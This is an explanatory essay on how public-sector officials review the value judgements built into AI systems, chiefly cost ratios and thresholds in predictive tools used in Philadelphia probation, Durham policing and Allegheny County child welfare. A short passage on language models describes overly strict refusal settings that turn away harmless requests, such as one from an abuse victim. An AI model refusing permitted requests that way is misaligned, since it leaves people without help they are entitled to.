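# How public-sector staff review value judgements embedded in AI systems before deployment

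## What a value judgement in an AI system is, and what reviewing one involves

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which families a social worker should visit, which benefit claims an inspector should check and what to tell a member of the public who asks a question online. Somebody in the organisation normally has to approve such a system before it goes into use. Much of what that person approves is technical, such as whether the software runs reliably and keeps personal data secure, but some of it is not. For example, a system that selects claims for inspection will select some from honest claimants, and there is no technical answer to how many honest claimants it is acceptable to investigate for each fraud found.

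A choice like that is a value judgement, meaning a choice in a system's design or behaviour that depends on what people think matters and that data alone cannot settle. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) gives an example from medical imaging. A hospital can set its software to miss as few infected cells as possible, which sends more healthy patients to surgery, or to spare more healthy patients from surgery, which leaves more infections undetected. The paper cites Kraemer and colleagues for the conclusion that people who hold different value judgements can each have a rational reason to design the same algorithm differently.

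For the purposes of approval, it is more useful to define value judgements narrowly, as choices where competent people could want different things and no further data would settle the disagreement. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) treats technical choices in general as value-laden, because they tend to promote characteristics that the builders think desirable. That may well be right, but an official using this wider definition would have to review almost every technical choice in the system.

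Reviewers are the officials, professionals and advisory panel members whom an organisation asks to approve a system before use. Many of the systems they see are predictive tools, which estimate the chance of a future event for a person or case. The organisation then usually picks a threshold, the score above which it flags a case or treats it differently. The two possible errors are a false alarm, where the tool flags a case but the predicted event would not happen, and a miss, where the tool does not flag a case but the event does happen. Reviewers also increasingly see language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write answers to requests.

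### Where value judgements enter a predictive tool

The earliest value judgement in an AI system is the decision to predict anything at all. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) counts this decision as a normative choice, along with the choices of what to predict and how to measure accuracy.

Choosing what an AI system should predict usually requires a judgement. Courts in parts of the United States use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so the score predicts re-arrest instead. Re-arrest is a proxy, meaning a recorded event that a tool predicts in place of what its users care about. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, object that arrests reflect where police patrol as well as who offends, and that police have historically patrolled communities of colour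 more heavily. A tool built on arrests therefore carries the effects of past policing into new scores. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) notes that healthcare tools sometimes use medical costs as a proxy for health, although a sick person who cannot get to a doctor has very low costs. A school that wants to predict "student success", an example from *Prejudiced Futures* (2025), has to decide which parts of success to count.

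Ordinary testing will not expose a bad proxy, because testers usually measure accuracy against that same proxy. They may therefore validate an algorithm that predicts the recorded event well but the intended one badly, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* adds the caveat that once somebody has chosen the outcome, the gap between re-arrest and re-offending is a fact that can be measured. So a reviewer has two separate questions to ask: whether this is the right outcome to predict, which is a value judgement, and how far the proxy differs from that outcome, which is not.

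Choosing data involves further choices, often about whose behaviour counts as normal. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from accepting food stamps after a fraud-detection system flagged their transactions. Mulligan and Bamberger recount that the suspicious signs were large purchases minutes apart, payments in whole dollars and unusually large bills from a few households. The stores served East African Muslim families. Women from those families often shopped in groups of two or three, made few trips because they lacked transport, ordered halal meat by dollar amount and sometimes bought a whole goat to freeze. None of this was evidence of fraud. Choosing between a single model for all shoppers and separate models for groups with different habits was a policy decision, but nobody seems to have treated it as one.

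The use of sex or race in the data is more obviously political. When a defendant named Loomis challenged Wisconsin's use of COMPAS at sentencing, the courts could not determine how the software used gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that the state had left the matter to the vendor. They also class the choice of statistical model as policy, citing PredPol, a policing tool that adapts a model of earthquakes and aftershocks to predict where crimes will follow earlier crimes. Whether that model suits crime seems at least half a question of fact, since crime either spreads in that pattern or it does not. The value judgement lies more in how well the model has to fit before police act on its predictions.

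Another value judgement is the choice of fairness definition, a stated rule for what equal treatment of groups means, such as equal rates of false alarms. Several such rules look reasonable, but some of them usually cannot be met at the same time. Amsterdam faced this conflict when it chose a definition for its welfare checks. A reviewer who wants to balance several measures still has to decide how much each one counts. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) examined this using COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, with two measures of accuracy and one of fairness. The overall assessment of the tool changed with the weights, and COMPAS came out best when all the weight went to the fairness measure.

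How scores are presented to users matters too. COMPAS gives a number from 1 to 10. In a well-known critique, ProPublica journalists grouped 1 to 4 as "low risk" and 5 to 10 as "high risk", but Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that COMPAS itself does not use these categories. Such groupings discard information. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, observe that two patients with nearly the same risk can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and receive different treatment, and that a woman with a 30% risk of cancer may be told only that she is "low-risk". They accept that emergency medicine needs simple categories because staff have little time to deliberate. Rules about using the score can also influence the user's decision. If a judge must justify on the record every departure from the tool's recommendation,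 agreeing with it is easier, and a judge who releases someone against the score is blamed if that person offends.

### From cost ratio to threshold

A few lines of algebra can turn a value judgement into a number, the threshold. The calculation starts from the cost ratio, R, which is how many false alarms a decision-maker considers as bad as one miss. If R is 4, the decision-maker judges that wrongly investigating four families is as bad as overlooking one child who comes to harm.

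Take a case with risk *p*, and count the harm of one false alarm as 1. If the agency flags the case, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If the agency leaves the case alone, the chance of a miss is *p* and each miss costs R, so the expected cost is R × *p*. Flagging is the better choice when

R × *p* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1 / (1 + R).

With R = 1 the threshold is 50%. With R = 4 it is 20%, and with R = 10 it is about 9%.

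An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, and the tool puts 100 of them at a 40% risk of harm, 300 at 15% and 600 at 3%. If those figures are right, harm will occur in 40, 45 and 18 cases respectively, or 103 in all.

| Cost ratio R | Threshold | Cases flagged | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 103 | 103 |
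| 4 | 20% | 100 | 60 | 63 | 123 |
| 10 | about 9% | 400 | 315 | 18 | 333 |

The predictions are the same in every row. Only the value judgement differs, and it determines whether the agency investigates nobody or 400 people. The last column shows that the version with the fewest errors flags no one and misses every harm. An official who asks the supplier for the "most accurate" tool is therefore implicitly asking for R = 1.

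In the example, most flags are false alarms even at R = 4, where 60 out of 100 people flagged would have come to no harm. This follows from the ratio, though it can look like a defect. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, similarly explains that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from an occasional fraud is much greater than the loss from refusing a legitimate payment.

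A reviewer also doesn't need to fix R exactly. In the example, any R between 1.5 and about 5.7 flags the same 100 people, and the 3% group is not flagged until R passes 32. Wynants and colleagues similarly suggest asking for sensible upper and lower limits on how many false alarms one would tolerate to find one true case, then showing results across that range.

Wynants and colleagues work through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe complications: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for unnecessary surgery and 0 for a healthy woman left alone. Finding and treating a cancer reduces the harm by 95 − 15 = 80, which is 16 times the harm of a needless operation, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6%. R uses this reduction rather than the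 full 95 because a cancer that doctors find still harms the patient, whereas the simple formula above assumes that correct decisions cause no harm. At 6%, the model catches 98% of the cancers and clears 61% of the women without cancer. At 31%, the threshold that minimises the total number of errors, it catches 88% and clears 85%. Doctors and patients may disagree on which threshold is better. Wynants and colleagues say that the two groups tend to judge such outcomes differently, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more.

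The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold of *p* implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − *p*) / *p* false alarms. As *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an agency that has a threshold has a cost ratio even if it has never discussed one, and anyone who knows the threshold can calculate it.

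Often nobody chose how to weigh the two kinds of error. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) reports that common software packages weight both equally unless the user changes the setting, and argues that leaving the default in place is itself a normative decision. Elkan similarly observes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so use an implicit threshold of 50%. Mulligan and Bamberger write that questions about such trade-offs "do not have answers in data". They report that Amazon sold its face-matching product Rekognition to police forces with a default confidence threshold of 80%, although the company's guide recommended 99% or more for many law-enforcement uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the default, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees.

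The point at which the developer builds the ratio in matters to reviewers. Developers can weight the two errors during training, which embeds the judgement in the model and changes its output. Or they can train the model first and apply the ratio afterwards to its probability estimates, as Elkan recommends for the standard methods he examines. The second approach keeps the prediction separate from the value judgement, so an official can change one without changing the other. It also makes it possible to show the consequences of different thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports them per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. A head of social services could read figures in that form without knowing any statistics.

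All of this assumes that the risks are calibrated, meaning that among cases scored at 30% the event happens in about 30 out of 100. It also assumes that the outcomes can be known, which is difficult when an agency intervenes, because once it removes a child from home, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. A deeper objection is that harms may not all be measurable on one scale. Long points out that needless detention before trial arguably violates a person's rights as well as harming them, and that philosophers have no settled way of weighing rights against welfare under uncertainty. The two kinds of error also harm different people. False alarms harm the defendant and the defendant's family, while misses harm possible victims. A decision-maker may reasonably refuse to add these harms together, but Long's reply that refusing does not remove the choice seems correct. Decision-makers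 who act on scores must choose a cutoff, and their choice reflects how bad they think each error is.

### Where value judgements enter a language model

A language model has no single number that plays this role. Its value judgements lie in several layers, and different organisations often control them.

The deepest layer is training. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, trace where people's preferences bear on building a machine-learning system, from permitting the use to selecting data, labelling examples and setting the training objective. Labelling involves value judgements because the people who label examples disagree, so somebody has to decide how to combine their answers and whose answers count. Developers of language models commonly ask people to compare or rate answers and then train the model towards the ones they prefer,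 which may make it more cautious, more blunt or more inclined to treat a question as having two sides. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few decision-makers typically settle such matters centrally.

On top of training, the developer or the agency can give a model standing instructions, which are placed before every conversation and which the user normally does not see. For example, a claimant might ask a benefits office's chatbot whether a recent cut to her payments was fair. The standing instructions could tell the model to explain the rules without taking a position, to set out the main arguments for and against the cut, or to refer her to an adviser. Each option gives priority to something different, and testing for factual accuracy cannot determine which to choose.

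A model may refuse a request because of its training, its instructions or a separate filter. Refusals involve the same two kinds of error as predictive tools. A strict setting makes the model refuse harmless questions, perhaps from a victim of abuse who needs to describe what happened, while a lax one lets it answer requests it should have declined. Reviewers cannot calculate the threshold as in the example above, because nobody has a list of future requests with the risk of each. They have to judge from samples of answers instead.

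Usage rules govern the people who use the model, not the model itself. The office might forbid staff to let the chatbot draft a decision letter, or allow it only if a caseworker checks every line. An agency that buys a finished model can generally write its own usage rules and many of the model's standing instructions, but it has little control over the training, so it also takes on the developer's value judgements.

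### Who reviews, and when

A senior official usually gives the sign-off, the formal act by which a named person or body allows a system to be used. Before that, frontline professionals such as social workers, probation officers and doctors contribute their knowledge of what a false alarm does to a family or a patient, and lawyers check whether the law permits the purpose and the data. Advisory panels bring in outside experts or residents, often without the power to stop the system. Bachmann and colleagues argue for giving such bodies a larger role, with the weight of each group's preferences itself decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Some agencies also commission an outside opinion. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how Allegheny County in Pennsylvania had two researchers analyse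 the ethics of its child-welfare tool before deployment.

Procurement officers may be the most important reviewers of value judgements in AI systems, and the least likely to see themselves as reviewers. Rubenstein argues in *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that when a government acquires AI, it is often buying the private designers' policy choices. Yet procurement officers work under rules about price and fair competition between suppliers. Mulligan and Bamberger found in 2019 that American agencies mostly had no say over how their systems balanced false alarms against misses. They cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was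 meant to solve. Part of the explanation is that federal law exempts contracts and internal management from the procedures for making policy. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, has said that its predictive modelling is internal enforcement policy on which it need not consult the public.

An organisation can ask for review when it decides whether to use AI for a task, when it writes the requirements or the tender, when test results arrive, and at the final sign-off. Changes are easier to make early on, but some of the value judgements do not exist yet. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of a public-sector machine-learning project, found that values such as open knowledge and control over data shaped the work from the outset as unwritten requirements, while the criteria for classifying material emerged only once the team saw what the model produced. One participant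 described business rules in the data that were "unknown to us and even to the product team". An official who approved that project's plan would have done so before the classification criteria existed, and one who first reviewed the system at the end would have found them already built in.

Approval may also be no more than a signature confirming that the paperwork is complete. Endorsement goes further, because the reviewer accepts a value judgement as right for the purpose and takes responsibility for it. Understanding a system means being able to explain or predict how it turns inputs into outputs, and with what effects. The head of the agency in the 1,000-case example could endorse R = 4 after ten minutes with the table without knowing how the tool arrived at 40% for anyone. People disagree about whether endorsement without that understanding is good enough.

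## Philadelphia and Durham: officials decide how many false alarms one missed offender is worth

In 2005 the leaders of Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department approached criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania with a problem that was partly about staffing. The department supervised most people on probation in the same way, whatever they had done, usually by meeting them for 10 to 15 minutes once a month. Its leaders wanted officers to spend more time on the people most likely to commit violent crimes and much less on those who posed little risk. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the forecasting tool that came out of this partnership. The department began using it in March 2009. Geoffrey Barnes and Jordan Hyatt ran the project, but they call the statistician Richard Berk its driving force.

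Early work, including *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009), separated people likely to be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years from everyone else, so a likely rapist or armed robber went into the safer group. The department asked for a wider definition once the forecasts were going to determine how closely officers supervised people. The partners settled on three groups. "High risk" meant a forecast of at least one serious offence within two years (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime), "moderate risk" meant only lesser offences, and "low risk" meant none.

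To set the cost ratio, the builders then asked the department's leaders how many times worse it was to put a future serious offender in a lower-risk group than to supervise somebody else as high risk by mistake. The leaders answered 10. The builders made a trial version with that ratio, and it put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could have supervised.

The leaders had spent several weeks studying caseloads and staffing, so they knew they could handle at most about 15% of cases as high risk and another 25–30% as moderate. After a few more trial versions, the ratio came down to about 2.6.

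### How builders make a random forest respect a ratio

The tool is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether a person was under 26 when first charged as an adult with a violent offence. Philadelphia's third model, which went into use in November 2011, had 500 trees and used 12 predictors. The software builds a forest as follows:

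1. It draws a random sample of past cases with known outcomes and sets the other cases aside.
2. It picks a few predictors at random (three in Philadelphia) and finds the one that best separates the sample by outcome, and the best place to split it.
3. It splits each resulting group again, with a new random choice of predictors each time, until everyone in a group had the same outcome or no further split helps. A new case that ends up in that group gets the group's outcome as the tree's vote.
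4. It repeats all this for hundreds of trees. The outcome with the most votes becomes the forecast.

Builders can apply the cost ratio at the first step, when they draw the sample for each tree. Fewer than 10% of Philadelphia's cases led to a serious offence, so trees grown on ordinary samples would seldom classify anyone as high risk. Builders can change this by over-representing serious offenders in the samples. This is a standard method, though Barnes and Hyatt explain the results of their adjustment more fully than how they made it.

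Suppose ten similar past cases include three serious offenders. A tree that stopped splitting at this group would vote seven to three against high risk. If the builder draws serious offenders three times as often, the same group counts as nine serious offenders and seven others, so the tree votes for high risk. Real trees keep splitting until the groups are tiny, but the effect is similar because more branches end in a high-risk vote.

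The builder then runs each past case through the trees built without it, and counts the false alarms and misses. If the balance is wrong, or the high-risk group is too big, the builder changes the sampling and grows another forest. Barnes and Hyatt estimate that they built, examined and discarded at least 30 forests to arrive at the three the department used.

This trial and error is necessary because the sampling controls only how readily the trees vote for high risk. The number of false alarms per miss also depends on how common serious offending is and how well the predictors identify it, and both can change when the tool is applied to new people.

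### What Philadelphia's leaders agreed to

The third model forecast 18,812 of 119,935 past cases as high risk. Of those forecasts, 7,112 were correct and 11,700 were false alarms. The model also missed 4,468 serious offenders. That is 2.6 false alarms for every miss, and Barnes and Hyatt conclude from this ratio that the department considered a miss slightly more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

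That doesn't quite follow, because the cost ratio in the threshold formula compares harms, whereas 2.6 is the number of false alarms the tool produced per miss. The two ratios can differ widely. In the invented 1,000-case example above, a cost ratio of 4 led to about one false alarm per miss, while a cost ratio of 10 led to more than 17. If a miss is 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, Philadelphia's two kinds of error did the same total harm, but that doesn't mean the total was as low as possible. A leader who answers "10" could mean either ratio.

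The confusion probably did little damage in Philadelphia, because the leaders soon saw what each trial version would do and no longer had to rely on a number alone. They therefore endorsed a pattern of errors and a caseload, which I think is a better basis for approval than a ratio stated in advance. Barnes and Hyatt write that balancing the errors "is not a job for a statistician", and they want senior managers to know the table of errors well, since the managers will have to live with the consequences.

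Workload clearly influenced the ratio the leaders chose, but it is less clear whether that was a mistake. They may have been learning how much harm a false alarm does. An officer who closely supervises a harmless person has less time for a dangerous one, and this problem grows with the size of the high-risk group. On that view, it was reasonable to move down from 10 false alarms per missed offender after seeing the consequences. Or the ratio may have stopped being a judgement about harm and become whatever the staffing allowed.

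Later events support the second explanation. On the same set of test cases, the number of false alarms per miss rose from 1.49 in the first model to 1.75 in the second and 2.03 in the third. Barnes and Hyatt attribute this to managers finding that they could cope with more high-risk forecasts, rather than to a new view of how bad serious crime is. They say managers could cope partly because many of the forecasts were for people whom officers already supervised as high risk, and partly because slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day.

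Staffing also limited who could count as dangerous. If the partners had included burglary, or looked five years ahead, actual serious offenders would have exceeded the 15% limit. The tool would then have had to produce more misses than false alarms, which the partners found unacceptable.

The burden on the person wrongly placed in the high-risk group gets much less attention. Barnes and Hyatt say a false alarm is undesirable because it is an unwarranted use of the agency's resources. But it also burdens the probationer, who has to report to an officer more often and had no part in setting the ratio. The ratio mattered in practice because the leaders told staff to follow the forecasts even when they disagreed vehemently.

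### Durham applies the method to people under arrest

Barnes later worked with Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). According to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, researchers installed it in mid-2016. HART sorts people under arrest into the same three groups, using 34 predictors and 509 decision trees. Its definition of a serious offence also includes firearms offences.

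A false alarm had a different consequence in Durham, where a suspect whom HART wrongly forecast as high risk could lose a chance to avoid prosecution. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a moderate-risk forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that aims to reduce reoffending without prosecuting participants in court. But the forecast was only advisory, and the custody officer, who decides what happens to a suspect after arrest, made the final decision.

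The main account of HART's error rates is Sheena Urwin's 2016 thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, and Barnes supervised the thesis. She writes that "the organisation" decided the cost ratios, but she doesn't name the people who did so or describe any trial versions they compared. She also doesn't mention an initial ratio that was later revised, as Philadelphia's first answer of 10 was.

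Urwin tested HART on every custody case from 2013, which the builders had not used. Barnes and Hyatt had done the same in Philadelphia with cases from 2001. The table compares these results with the estimates from the data used to build each tool.

| | Philadelphia, building data | Philadelphia, 2001 cases | Durham, building data | Durham, 2013 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 119,935 | 15,088 | about 104,000 | 14,882 |
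| Forecast high risk | 15.7% | 14.9% | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Forecast moderate risk | 33.4% | 26.3% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Forecast low risk | 50.9% | 58.8% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| False alarms per miss (high risk) | 2.62 | 2.03 | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| Serious offenders whom the tool forecast as high risk | 61.4% | 35.0% | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| High-risk forecasts that were correct | 37.8% | 20.9% | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| All forecasts that were correct | 66.1% | 57.8% | 68.5% | 62.8% |

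In both places the tool made more errors of each kind on new cases, but misses increased faster, so the ratio of false alarms to misses fell. Some loss of accuracy on new cases is normal. Barnes and Hyatt point out that the 2001 group offended slightly less than later groups, and Urwin reports more serious offending after the 2013 arrests.

The early estimates may also have been too high because the same people appear repeatedly in the data. More than a third of the offenders in the data used to build Philadelphia's tool had more than one case, so a tree could learn from one of a person's cases and then be tested on another as if it were new. An official who approved the tool based on the first column would have expected it to catch about three in five serious offenders, but it caught about one in three in the 2001 cases.

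Urwin emphasises a more reassuring figure, writing that the force can be 98% sure of avoiding the worst error, a low-risk forecast for somebody who goes on to commit a serious offence. This error occurred in 108 of the 2013 cases, about 2.4% of the low-risk forecasts. But 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 88% of all suspects committed no serious offence within two years.

The figure also leaves out most of the misses. In roughly 730 further cases, HART forecast moderate risk and the person then committed a serious offence. These misses arguably should have worried the force most, because moderate risk was the group eligible for Checkpoint.

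HART's forest was already fixed, so it could not have become more cautious in response to the 2013 cases, although Urwin also says it did. Overestimates of risk did increase relative to underestimates when she counts all three groups together. But for high-risk forecasts, where the ratio mattered most, false alarms per miss fell from 2.80 to 2.18.

In late 2016 the force also asked custody officers for their own forecasts, without letting them see HART's. Across 888 cases the officers and the tool agreed 56% of the time. Officers forecast high risk in 6% of cases and HART in 15%, and both forecast it in fewer than 2%. Urwin suggests that officers may not apply any cost ratio.

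A simpler explanation is that the officers were answering a different question. They had to say on the form whether they thought the suspect would commit a serious offence. A reasonable person says yes only if that seems more likely than not, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad (a cost ratio of 1). HART's builders had deliberately made it forecast high risk more readily. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how bad a miss is, and would have remained even if the officers' estimates of every suspect's chance of offending had matched HART's. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that a two-year pilot later found HART slightly better overall than custody sergeants.

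### Postcodes, commercial profiles and the end of HART

The public dispute about HART mostly concerned its data. One predictor was the first part of the suspect's postcode, with separate categories for the 25 most common areas. Urwin acknowledges that arrests partly reflect where police patrol, the problem described earlier for COMPAS. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by the campaign group Fair Trials, quotes a warning that police could target the postcodes with the highest forecasts and make more arrests there, which builders would then use as outcomes to train the next version. Fair Trials objects that Durham kept using the tool despite this.

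Commercial profiling data raised a related concern. Best Practice AI's *Durham Police Constabulary improves custody decisions by predicting whether offenders will re-offend*, a case-study directory entry, says the model used profiles from the data company Experian covering family composition, occupation and names linked to ethnicity. A directory entry is weak evidence for these details. If it is right, though, the public descriptions of HART were not very informative, since Oswald and colleagues describe the predictors as limited to data held within the force's own systems. That could be literally true if the force had bought the profiles, but few readers would guess that purchased data was included.

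Urwin argues in defence that a force can leave out any predictor it considers unfair, provided it accepts that the forecasts may become less accurate and that victims may suffer as a result. She also makes the good point that the forecasts should be compared with the judgement of custody officers, which may be just as biased. She notes that 97% of the people arrested in Durham are white, which makes racial bias a smaller concern there than in American cities. This does not address the worry that using postcodes penalises people for living in poor areas.

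Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, used the case to develop ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police forces considering such tools. The letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Under "accuracy", a force has to ask whether it can justify the percentages of false alarms and misses, what follows from a wrong forecast, and whether the tool's specification matches the policing aim. Under "granularity", it has to consider its reasons for any precautionary approach to misses, and whether broad groupings in the data could introduce bias.

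A force that answered these questions properly would have to defend its ratio in writing, which Urwin's thesis does not do for Durham's. But the checklist does not specify who should choose the ratio or what they should see beforehand, so a force could complete it after a data scientist had already chosen the ratio. Oswald and colleagues also argue that some decisions, such as those affecting the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial, should be off limits to these tools, whatever the ratio.

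Durham stopped using HART in 2021. The force, quoted by Fair Trials, attributed this to the resources needed "to constantly refine and refresh the model" and to meet ethical and legal oversight requirements. In 2016, Urwin had suggested that changes in offending might require the force to rebuild the model regularly, and that it should consider the cost. Officials also need to review the ratio of false alarms to missed offenders regularly, because the balance of errors they approved will change as offending does.

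### The choices that the ratio does not cover

Asking officials for a cost ratio makes one value judgement explicit and lets them change it later. Philadelphia changed its ratio across three models, and Barnes and Hyatt could report how the errors changed and why. But the ratio applies only after somebody has decided what counts as an error, and in both cities that depended on the choice of outcome and data.

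In Philadelphia, a false alarm was a person whom the tool forecast as high risk but who was not charged with a serious offence in the city within two years. Charges are a proxy for crime, with the weaknesses described earlier for arrests. The number of false alarms also depends on the two-year limit. In the 2001 group, 21% of the people forecast as high risk had a new serious offence within two years, and nearly 45% had one within eight. Barnes and Hyatt reasonably infer that many of the false alarms were wrong only about the timing, but most of the high-risk group still had no such offence after eight years, long after most of their probation had ended.

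The builders made many of the other choices for convenience or predictive power. They used only records that the department's computers could retrieve instantly. They counted past charges instead of convictions because charges seemed to contain more information, although the department answers to judges and had some desire to rely on what courts had proved. The third model also used zip codes, and it forecast more than a quarter of cases from one West Philadelphia zip code as high risk. Barnes and Hyatt ask whether an address could bring race into the model indirectly, but leave the question open.

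The builders reply that agencies do take part in these choices. Philadelphia's leaders asked for the wider definition of serious crime. They also insisted on predictors for juvenile offending, past sexual offences and the seriousness of the current case. These added little accuracy, but the leaders thought them politically necessary to defend the tool. Barnes and Hyatt say that after seeing the first model, an agency can revisit nearly every earlier decision, including the outcomes and the time limit. Urwin similarly insists that the organisation controls which predictors go into the model.

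I find this reply convincing for Philadelphia's definition of "high risk", but weaker for the data. The builders showed the leaders what a ratio of 10 would do by making a version with that ratio and counting the results. They could have done the same for the other choices by training one forest on convictions and another without zip codes, then showing the leaders how many more offenders each would miss and whom it would stop flagging. Neither Barnes and Hyatt nor Urwin describes officials making that comparison.

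## Allegheny County: an ethics review and the design choices behind a child-welfare score

Philadelphia's leaders chose the balance of errors themselves, but nobody showed them the effects of the other design choices. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, instead asked two academics whether its tool as a whole was ethical before the county began using it to score reports of child neglect in August 2016. They approved it with conditions. Later critics focused on design choices that the review had mentioned only briefly or not at all.

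### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours call the county's hotline when they suspect that someone is mistreating a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect. For all other reports, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Before the tool, they screened out 52% of these reports. Screeners could look up a family's history in the county's linked records, but they struggled to review it all, and the county could not ensure that they used it consistently.

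*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) gives the developers' account of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology won the contract in 2014. Using past reports, the team tested more than 800 variables covering jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits, mental-health treatment and earlier contact with child welfare, and kept 112. The first version of the tool had two models. One estimated the chance that the county would place a child in foster care within two years if it investigated a report. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it did not investigate. Later versions predict only removal from home.

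The screener first checks the details with the caller and adds any missing members of the household, as the county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The software then gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest one. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the county investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

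The score is a rank, and each step covers 5% of the children in past reports. A score of 20 means that a child is in the top 5%, but it is easy to misread as meaning that removal is nearly certain. In the developers' test data, 36% of the children in the top 7% had entered foster care within two years, as had 16% of those in the next 25%.

A cut-off of 18 covers the top 15% of children, so it falls within that second band. If the chance of removal at the cut-off was between 16% and 36%, the formula given earlier implies that the county treated leaving alone a child it would have removed as about two to five times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. This is a rough estimate from published figures, but neither the ethics review nor the county's reply contains one.

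### Predicting the county's own decisions

Removal from home is an awkward proxy for serious harm because it is a decision the authorities make. The county may have removed some children who were safe and left others in danger. Re-arrest has a similar weakness as a proxy for crime, but in Allegheny the agency that supplies the outcome data also acts on the score.

The developers knew this. Ideally they would have tracked what happened to children when nobody intervened after a call, but no such data exist. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. Only 21 children had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a call, and the county had screened out 10 of those calls. Official findings of neglect had no consistent meaning for this type of report. Removal was common enough to predict, and it at least showed that staff had been seriously worried about a child.

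To test whether the score also tracked harm, the developers compared it with records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Among children who had ever scored 20, 3.14% had visited the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who had never scored above 1. The rate of visits for accidental falls was only 1.4 times as high. This is encouraging, because a score that reflected only official attention would be less likely to rise so steeply with assaults. However, some of these injuries happened before the call and may have prompted it. A stricter comparison used only scores from the two years before a hospital visit. Children who came in after an assault had averaged 15.0, and those who came in after a fall had averaged 12.0. The score therefore seems to contain information about danger, though less than the first comparison suggests.

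The tool could still reproduce bias. If staff remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, a model that learns from removals will rate the Black children as higher risk. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that the tool can also influence the outcomes used to judge it. Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot directly sway their decisions. But it affects whom the county investigates, and removals usually result from an investigation.

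### The ethics review and the county's reply

The reviewers were Eileen Gambrill, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Tim Dare, from the University of Auckland. In *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), they commented on two papers the developers wrote in February and March 2016, one about using the tool at the call centre and the other about racial disparities. They finished the review before the launch, and the county published it in 2017.

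Dare and Gambrill's main argument was that the county should compare the tool with the decisions staff already make, which also contain errors and bias, because somebody has to decide what to do about every call. They considered predictive tools more accurate than professionals or paper checklists. They therefore called the tool "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations, and added that failing to use the most accurate method would also raise ethical problems.

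They also thought it important that the county would score families only after a call, when it had some reason to look at their records, rather than at every child's birth. Their conditions included staff training, limits on who could see the scores, continued monitoring, and enough money for services that help families.

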